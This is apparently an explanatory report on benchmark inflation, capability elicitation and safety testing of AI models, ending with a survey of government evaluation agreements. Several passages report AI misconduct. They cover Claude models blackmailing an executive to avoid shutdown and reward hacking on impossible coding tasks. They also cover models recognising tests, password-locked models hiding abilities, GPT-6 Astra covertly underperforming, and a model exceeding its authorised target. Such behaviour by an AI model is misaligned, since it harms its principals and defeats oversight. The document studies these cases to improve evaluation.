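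In the medical benchmark MIMIC-CDM, a model diagnoses a patient from their history and test results. The benchmark has no training split, and creating one would require doctors to label the cases. Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, scored 21.9% at first, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after both stages. MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached roughly the level of human doctors. A hospital that compared these models with a specially trained rival on their original scores would have underrated them. However, the models received all the information at once, so the results don't show whether they could decide which tests to order.

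For a very small model on GSM8K, the two-stage method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for supervised training. But the two-stage method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look completely different, so a majority vote between them means little. Wang and Heckel also haven't tried it on agents. These are serious gaps, since many important benchmarks now test coding agents.

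Neither version of train-before-test corrects for leaked test items. Practice makes the other models better at the task, but it doesn't give them the answers that one model has memorised, so the evaluator has to remove leaked items before comparing the scores.

### Models that outsiders can't fine-tune

Train-before-test also requires someone to train the model. Leading developers usually keep their weights private, and some don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt respond that this is the provider's fault, and that wider use of the method would give providers a reason to allow fine-tuning. They may be right in the long run, but in the meantime, evaluators of closed models need another option.

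The developer could do the training itself, using the evaluator's practice data and stopping rules, and then let the evaluator test the result. This would keep the weights private. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer to follow the instructions, and a comparison of several closed models would need every developer's cooperation. If a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the evaluator can control the data. But the service may hide the training method, so the same data might not give two companies' models the same practice.

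Custom practice tasks are another problem. If one developer has trained on 100,000 tasks that nobody else can get, training its rivals' models on a few thousand public examples may not bring them to the same level. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that such practice could be hard to correct for.

An audit avoids these problems because the evaluator only has to ask the model questions. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit for closed models that compares accuracy on public questions with accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. To test it, the researchers trained four models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions. The audit showed only about 6 points of inflation, because it can't detect gains that carry over to the rewritten questions. New wording alone is not enough for an audit benchmark. The rewritten ARC questions kept the original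 answer options, so a model could still use an answer it had memorised.

### Calculating a discount from an audit benchmark

In the sample disclosure statement, the hypothetical Model A's score rose from 75% to 84% after training for the test. Suppose the evaluator also has Model A's scores on an audit benchmark, and the scores of a rival, Model B, that was trained for neither test.

| Model | Benchmark, % | Audit benchmark, % | Gap, points |
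|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before practice | 75 | 68 | 7 |
| Model A after practice | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| Model B, no practice | 76 | 69 | 7 |

The audit benchmark is harder, so even a model that hasn't practised scores lower on it. Model B's gap of 7 points is an estimate of that difference in difficulty. After practice, Model A's gap is 14 points, so its excess gap is 14 − 7 = 7 points. The evaluator subtracts this from Model A's benchmark score to get a corrected score of 84 − 7 = 77.

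Model A's earlier scores give the same discount. The practice raised its score by 9 points on the benchmark and 2 on the audit, so 7 of the 9 points did not carry over. With real models, the two calculations may give different discounts. If they do, the comparison with the model's own earlier version is better, provided that nothing except the practice has changed.

If the evaluator has to rely on Model B, the discount also depends on accurate disclosure of Model B's training. Suppose Model B had secretly been trained for the benchmark and would otherwise have scored 72. Its gap without that training would be 3 points, so Model A's discount should have been 11. Using several reference models reduces the risk that one bad choice will distort the discount, and shows how much the gap varies among models that weren't trained for the benchmark.

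The calculation simplifies in a revealing way:

corrected score = 84 − [(84 − 70) − (76 − 69)] = 70 + (76 − 69) = 77.

Model A's benchmark score of 84 cancels out, so its corrected score is its audit score plus the 7 points by which the audit is harder, or 70 + 7 = 77. Its corrected lead over Model B is 77 − 76 = 1 point, the same as its lead on the audit, 70 − 69. The correction therefore adds no evidence about which model is better. It converts the audit result to the benchmark scale readers already know, and its accuracy depends on the audit's.

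The conversion also fails near the top of the scale. A model that scored 95% on the audit would get an impossible corrected score of 102%. When scores are that high, an evaluator should estimate the relationship between the two tests from many reference models, or just report the audit score.

### How uncertain the discount is

Chance affects all four scores in the calculation. If each test has 500 items and the errors are independent, the standard error of the excess gap is

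√[(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.69 × 0.31) ÷ 500] ≈ 0.0385,

or just under 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the discount runs from about −0.5 to 14.5 points. The practice might have inflated the score by twice as much as the estimate, or not at all. The interval for the corrected score runs from about 70 to 84, so an evaluator who published only "77" would be giving a false impression of precision.

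Longer tests would help, but each would need about 7,400 items to bring the standard error down to 1 point. Comparing the two versions of Model A item by item reduces the error without adding items. Suppose that practice turned 60 wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones on the benchmark, and that the corresponding numbers on the audit were 40 and 30. The gains are still 9 and 2 points, but the standard error of the difference between them is now about 2.4 points. The interval for the discount narrows to roughly 2.4 to 11.6 points, which excludes zero.

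Evaluators should ask for the results on each item as well as the totals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a separate record for each model, with its public score, its score on comparable unseen items, the difference between them and the uncertainty of each figure. A small difference with a wide uncertainty interval is not evidence that the public score is free of inflation, because the audit may have been too small to detect any.

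The corrected lead of 1 point over Model B has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the two models are effectively tied. The top model on a leaderboard has usually had some luck, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) advises developers to claim the best result only if their lead is larger than luck would explain. Halving the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the top score takes about four times as many tasks. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, found that the order of closely matched models can depend on which items a benchmark includes, even when the ranking as a whole is stable. They want anyone who relies on a lead of less than one point to show that it would hold with a different selection of items.

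### Does discounting punish real learning?

The audit method does not subtract any gain that also appears on another test of the skill. If it subtracted the whole 9 points from Model A's score, the developer could reasonably object that the model learned something from the practice, and that nobody takes marks away from a student for studying.

In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, practice on MBPP raised Olmo 3's score more on HumanEval than on MBPP. The excess gap is therefore negative, so there is nothing to subtract and a developer could fairly report the full MBPP score. But with MuSR and True Detective, the method would remove nearly all of the gain.

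The objection could still be right if the audit does not measure a real improvement. True Detective may have been too hard for Olmo 3, and NAEP may not have measured some of what Texas pupils had learned. In either case, the discount would remove points that reflected real improvement. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using at least two audit benchmarks, choosing them before seeing the results, and checking that models without the task-specific training score well above chance on them.

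Train-before-test can be unfair to developers in another way. Suppose one developer spends months teaching its model to solve word problems, and a rival's model learns to solve them just as well from the evaluator's practice data. The two models then get the same score. The first is still more useful to a customer who wants word problems solved today, so that customer should look at the ordinary score.

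Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their approach to the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. Those runners were better at racing in Mexico City, but their times there were a poor guide to who would win at sea level. Similarly, 84% is a fair score for what Model A can do on the benchmark's task, and 77% is a better estimate of the wider skill. Publishing both scores, clearly labelled, gives the developer credit for the practice without misleading anyone about how far the gain extends.

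### When neither method is possible

If an evaluator can't fine-tune the models and has no suitable audit benchmark, the easiest remedy is to narrow the claim to one that the score still supports. For example, the evaluator can report that "Model A scores 84% on this benchmark after training on 5,000 of its practice questions" without correcting the score. Claiming that "Model A is better at reasoning than Model B" would require a correction, so the evaluator should not make that claim from the benchmark scores alone.

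If the developer has supplied a score from before the practice, the evaluator can give a range. For Model A, this runs from 75, if none of the gain carried over, to 84, if all of it did. The range is not a confidence interval, and it holds only if the earlier version hadn't practised. It may still be enough for a decision. A buyer who needs at least 70 can go ahead, while one who needs 80 should ask for more evidence.

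Without the earlier score, the evaluator can't set the lower end of the range, but can still check whether a large discount would change the decision. In the 56-model study, practice raised older models' GSM8K scores by about 22 points, so a buyer could consider whether Model A would still be the best choice at 62%. This doesn't estimate Model A's inflation, but if Model A would still be the best choice, the missing score matters much less.

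The last option is to leave the score out. This is right when test items have leaked and nobody can tell which ones, or when the developer won't describe its training and the claim depends on general ability. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) tested several models for signs of contamination and concluded that similar scores can differ substantially in credibility. In a table of bare numbers, a doubtful 84 looks the same as a sound one, and many readers don't read the footnotes. The evaluator should explain the omission in the empty cell so that readers don't assume nobody ran the test.

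### Choosing a treatment

The table summarizes these options. It doesn't cover tests for dangerous capabilities, where practice has a different role. In every case, the evaluator should remove any known leaked items first.

| Claim | Full disclosure, with scores before and after practice | Partial disclosure, with no earlier score or no amounts | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task after training | Report the score as it is, with the training beside it | Report the score "after an unknown amount of practice" and confirm it on fresh items | Report only a score on fresh items that the developer has never seen |
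| The model has the wider skill | Subtract the excess gap and give the interval. Without an audit, give the range from the earlier score to the later one | Subtract the excess gap, using untrained reference models. Without an audit, make no claim about the wider skill | Report the audit score alone. Without an audit, leave the score out |
| The model is better than another | Use train-before-test, or compare audit scores | Use train-before-test with plenty of practice data, or compare audit scores | Compare audit scores. Without an audit, don't rank the model |

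The treatments become stricter from left to right so that developers gain nothing by staying silent. If a rival developer gave its model the same training as Model A but disclosed none of it, the developer would have to accept an audit or go without a published score for general ability, rather than simply keep the model's 84.

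## When the test is for dangerous capabilities or safe behaviour

The discounts described so far lower a score, because a model trained for a benchmark usually looks more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, the worse mistake is to underestimate the model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the model task-specific training themselves and basing the release decision on the higher score.

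Other safety tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people when deception would help it reach a goal. If the developer has trained the model on scenarios like those in the test, the model may behave well in those scenarios without behaving any better elsewhere. A good result may therefore need to be discounted, as an ordinary benchmark score does.

### Why evaluators train a model for a danger test

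Suppose evaluators set a danger threshold at 60%. A model scores 41% as released and 57% after they train it on similar tasks. In a danger test, they count the whole 16-point gain, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they would ask how much of it to subtract. They also add a margin for error. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval reaches about 61%, so they can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. Someone who saw only the 41% score would have thought the model was well below the threshold.

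In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) gives several reasons to measure what a model can do after moderate improvement. People may fine-tune a model whose weights are public or stolen, and the developer's employees can modify it too. Even if nobody outside the company has access to the weights, many users will try prompts and tools that the evaluators didn't think of. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

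A model can score far below its ability just because a task is unfamiliar, as the small medical model did before practice with one labelled case nearly doubled its diagnostic score. If a test for dangerous capabilities underestimated a model in the same way, the developer could release it without the safeguards it needs.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They pointed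 out that assessments of earlier open models had mostly measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a retrained version.

The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero. They then trained it to use a web browser and do biology tasks. The training data included questions from several published biology benchmarks, which would be suspicious if the team had been advertising the model's general knowledge of biology.

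For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained on the easier challenges, used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites containing solutions and did not report the trained model's scores on the sets it had practised on. A test for dangerous capabilities still needs these usual precautions against contamination, because the model should practise the task as much as possible without seeing the answers.

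The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could browse the web. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The zero is good evidence of how the released model responds to such requests, but almost no evidence of its knowledge of the subject.

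Cybersecurity training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and other elicitation methods added at most four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training couldn't raise the score by removing refusals. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that more practice on cybersecurity didn't fix.

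The retrained models scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every internal test. On outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its safety policy's threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

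This is much better evidence than the released model's scores, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that further pre-training might have added knowledge. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, which the team did not fine-tune for this study. They didn't fine-tune rival open models either, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk. Overestimating the added risk is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

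### How much elicitation is enough

METR's guidelines divide a test suite into a development set, on which evaluators may improve the model, and a test set for the final score. They should at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They then study its failures on the development set and treat them differently according to the cause:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix and says little about ability, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators correct these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
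- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Evaluators try to train it away on the development set, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.
- A trade-off has a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of time. Evaluators can correct these during the final test or try to fix them beforehand.

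If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version, in case the extra training has lowered the test score. At the end, the evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team should then try to find one.

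METR also advises developers not to train on solutions to the test tasks. Memorised solutions could cause a false alarm, which might delay a useful model or lead to unnecessary safeguards. But before evaluators exclude a high-scoring task, they should collect specific evidence that the model had memorised its solution. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss a high score, whereas in an ordinary benchmark it should fall on the developer advertising the score.

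When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. In notes on the same material, METR warns that evaluators could underestimate a model if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a particular failure, or overestimate it if they treat real failures as spurious.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes similar practices among the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers. For testing, some keep versions of their models that refuse less often, "potentially including additional fine-tuning for capabilities of concern". The Forum recommends matching the effort to what realistic attackers could achieve and leaving room for later improvements in technique. A developer can also treat a result as valid for only a limited time, which is sensible because better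 methods can make a released model more capable after the evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The Institute asks its researchers to set a proper baseline, prevent data leakage and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. Its examples of elicitation include better prompts, tools and several attempts at an answer, but not fine-tuning. Evaluators who say they "elicited" a model's capabilities could therefore mean anything from rewriting a few prompts to weeks of reinforcement learning.

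Developers have often left this unclear. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological test reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet in all three the list of elicitation conditions was among the less complete parts. Without a full list, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because the developer didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

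Training can also help when a model conceals what it can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning was effective at recovering the hidden abilities, but could be unreliable without high-quality examples of the task. Evaluators may lack such examples when a model is better at the task than the people who would write them. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

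If a score rises after training, evaluators may not know whether the model had been hiding the ability or has just learned it. This often doesn't matter for a release decision, since an attacker could do the same training. But evaluators do need to disclose what they didn't try. If they couldn't fine-tune the model, they should say so next to a reassuring score, because the result then covers only what they could get from the model without fine-tuning.

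### Anthropic's training on blackmail scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of tests for what it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known one, a model working for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic wanted to train this behaviour out of its models.

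In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began by training a model specifically for the test. They generated tens of thousands of "honeypots", scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model didn't take the unethical option. They then tested it on three families of scenarios, covering blackmail, sabotage of another AI's research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic pre-trained Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail test, so the pre-training data could not have included descriptions of that test.

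Training on examples of good behaviour alone did surprisingly little. The team got much better results when the model also reasoned about its values in the responses. To produce these responses, they added instructions to the prompt, then removed them before training. They also tried a very different dataset, "difficult advice", in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over the three families.

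| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size, millions of tokens | Harmful actions on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, harmful action avoided | 30 | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with reasoning about values | about 29 | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1% |

The last two datasets performed equally well on the honeypot tests, though one required more resources. The team checked whether the improvement extended further by using an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures, and the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training against the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much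 in general.

A reader would learn little about this training from the number of examples. To make the difficult-advice data, the team had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%, almost as high as with no training. A disclosure statement for safety training should therefore describe what the examples teach as well as how many there are.

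The honeypot tests were not entirely independent of the difficult-advice data either, because the team tried many datasets and compared them by their honeypot results, much as developers choose a data mixture by its benchmark score. The wider assessment is better evidence that the advice training changed the model's general behaviour, although it was also Anthropic's own test.

### The same good score from two kinds of training

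Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these honeypots, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from the misalignment tests. If the prompts were independent, the true rate would very likely be below 0.014%.

The 52,000 prompts were variations on a few scenarios, so they can't show how the model would behave in a different kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues later reported that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the honeypots, but it does show that two models can both score close to zero on the blackmail test and still behave quite differently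 elsewhere.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic warned in the Sonnet 4.5 card that the model often considered this possibility, which made its behaviour in more realistic settings harder to predict. Anthropic declined to report full results on these scenarios in the Haiku 4.5 card for the same reason, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. By the time it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the misalignment tests for evidence about this risk.

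Researchers have tried to measure how much this recognition matters by suppressing the patterns inside the model that accompany it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this increased misconduct in Sonnet 4.5 in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found no change on the sabotage and framing tests and a slight increase in blackmail under some versions of the procedure. Recognition therefore seems to explain only part of the good results.

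### Familiar and unfamiliar coding tasks

The Opus 4.5 card also compares familiar with unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic measured "reward hacking", in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task through a shortcut, such as writing a program that recognises the checks and returns the expected answers. It took one set of problems from its own training distribution, choosing ones on which earlier models had often cheated. Another set contained impossible tasks, so the model could only give up or cheat. The table shows the share of attempts that an automated classifier labelled as cheating.

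| Model | Coding problems from the training distribution | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, cheating disappeared on the familiar problems but fell by only about a third on the impossible tasks. Haiku 4.5 cheated more than Opus 4.5 on the familiar problems but much less on the impossible ones.

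Familiarity probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because an impossible task is a harder test of honesty than a solvable one. Anthropic would need solvable problems from outside the training distribution to separate the two effects. The 0% alone would have given readers a far better opinion of Opus 4.5, but Anthropic identified where the first set came from and printed the less flattering results beside it.

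The same information would help readers interpret a result from September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier incident involving Hugging Face informed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI had trained Astra on scenarios based on the same incident, the drop would show that the training worked on that type of scenario. If it hadn't, the drop would be stronger evidence of a general change.

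### When safety training should count

A developer could fairly reply that safety training is supposed to change the result of a safety test. A developer that finds its model commits blackmail would be irresponsible not to train it to stop. The test is meant to measure the trained model, since that is the one customers will use, rather than the model's tendencies before that training. If the training makes the model behave well, the score should count in full.

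Training on the tested scenario makes sense when the test covers nearly all of the behaviour in question. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a specific jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. Developers can sensibly train on that trick and check the result with fresh examples of it. But Kutasov and colleagues regard the blackmail test, which involves a fictional executive, as representing a much broader failure, and Anthropic mainly wants to know about that failure. Training on the blackmail scenario could stop the blackmail without fixing its cause.

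The reply therefore depends on whether the training generalises. A developer can test this by training two copies of a model, one with the safety data and one without, and comparing them on familiar and unfamiliar scenarios. Suppose the training cuts harmful actions from 22% to 3% in familiar scenarios and from 20% to 18% in unfamiliar ones. The reductions are 86% and 10%, so most of the improvement is specific to the test. If the unfamiliar rate fell to 4% instead, an 80% reduction, the developer could reasonably claim a general improvement.

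The unfamiliar scenarios have to differ in kind from those used in training. Changing the names and the company in a blackmail scenario is not enough. Someone who did not design the training should choose the test scenarios, and the developer should not use the results to pick its training data. Variety also matters more than the number of runs. If a model behaves well in 60 independently chosen scenarios, its true failure rate could still be about 5% (3 ÷ 60), and another 1,000 versions of the same 60 would do little to lower that figure.

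The evidence of generalisation would be stronger if the good behaviour continued when the model showed no sign of recognising a test, and if it survived later training. The Anthropic team found that models that were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning stayed better aligned during it. Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so it is less certain that the methods keep working on more capable ones.

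Good results on unfamiliar tests would still leave other scenarios untested. Anthropic had already reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios before its follow-up in the summer of 2026. In the follow-up, it searched a broad range of simulated workplaces and still found harmful conduct in frontier models from several developers, such as altering records and hiding a code change. Evaluators therefore need to keep writing new scenarios. Anthropic's researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that such conduct can happen but not how often.

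The table shows what readers need to know for each purpose.

| Purpose of the test | Likely direction of error | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| To show a wider ability | Too high if the model practised for the test | The task-specific training, and the scores before and after it |
| To rule out a dangerous capability | Too low if nobody trained the model for the test, or if it refused or held back. Too high if it had seen the solutions | The elicitation methods used and not used, the amount of training, the number of attempts, whether evaluators removed refusals, and the best score |
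| To show safe behaviour | Too favourable if the model trained on similar scenarios or recognised the test | Any similar scenarios in the training data, whether test results guided the choice of data, signs that the model recognised the test, and results on unfamiliar scenarios |

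## What government evaluation agreements ask and could ask

A government that tests a model before release can find out how the developer trained it more easily than most evaluators can, because it can make disclosure a condition of the agreement and promise to keep the information confidential. No published US agreement or order requires a developer to say whether it trained a model for the government's tests. But the government has not published its agreements with developers or the framework the White House completed in August 2026, so officials may be asking privately.

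### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not cover what a developer had to tell the institute about training. The memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

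The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs", Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports.

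Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This prevents refusals from hiding what a model can do, but a model may still fail because it hasn't been trained on the task. NIST did not state whether CAISI may fine-tune the models on a task, or whether developers must report any task-specific training they have already done.

### Executive Order 14409

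On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

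Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are working on is covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. News reports often describe this period as 30 days before public release, but that is not the wording of the order. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

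The order protects the developer's secrets through measures such as confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, but it never mentions training. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about their training data.

Developers may have strong reasons to take part even though the process is voluntary. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market while the company worked with officials on security. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival will want to cooperate and to get a result that doesn't alarm officials.

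### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline and reviewed it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reports that the companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This advice is sensible because a result for an early version may be weak evidence about the model that customers get.

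The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains. The first release, in September, was 132 pages long, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

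On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of those records, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The framework's terms are not public. The government argues that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that argument.

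More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the secret framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies know rules that their competitors don't. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

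The government has a good case for keeping the test tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train on them, but a much weaker one for hiding the questions it asks developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that Trump's order makes the benchmarking classified but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But a developer that learns in advance that it will have to describe its training gains little unfair advantage, and would probably keep better records.

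### Rules outside the US agreements

The UK AI Security Institute also gets access to models through agreements with developers, but the detailed terms are not public. NIST (2025) reported that the institute's work with CAISI on OpenAI and Anthropic systems led both companies to publish accounts of security improvements. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute asks developers about task-specific training.

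The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to calling for disclosure of task-specific training. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating models with up-to-date elicitation methods, including fine-tuning, and to matching the effort a realistic attacker would make. They also commit to rigorous testing, which includes keeping test data out of training. The Code lists relevant training data among the information that evaluation teams may need. These rules address contamination and weak elicitation, but a developer could follow them without reporting that it had trained a model on thousands of imitations of a test.

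California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while letting government bodies verify their claims. The law doesn't specifically require developers to disclose task-specific training, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that volunteered a false account of its training for a test of dangerous capabilities might therefore break the law.

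NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. The draft gives evaluators voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, but does not require developers to describe their training.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more demanding about test data. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that companies describe their training and test data and explain how they kept the two independent, for example by collecting them at different hospitals. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that wants permission to sell a device has good reason to follow it. The FDA doesn't need to be suspicious of task-specific training, because the company is claiming only that its software can do one job for new patients.

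| Text | Public? | What developers must report about training for the test |
|---|---|---|
| US agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Announcements only | Unknown |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Nothing |
| White House framework, August 2026 | No | Unknown |
| UK institute's access terms | Not in detail | Unknown |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | No specific report, but they must keep test data out of training |
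| California's SB 53 | Yes | Nothing specific |
| NIST's AI 800-2 | Yes, as a draft | Nothing |
| FDA draft guidance | Yes | How they kept test data independent (recommended) |

### What CAISI's non-public tests found

CAISI's published evaluations of several Chinese models show what a government can learn without the developer's help. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which it calls "held-out and uncontaminated". One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The other was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

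DeepSeek's own results put the model level with US models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in its setup. The table shows five of the nine benchmarks, with scores in per cent.

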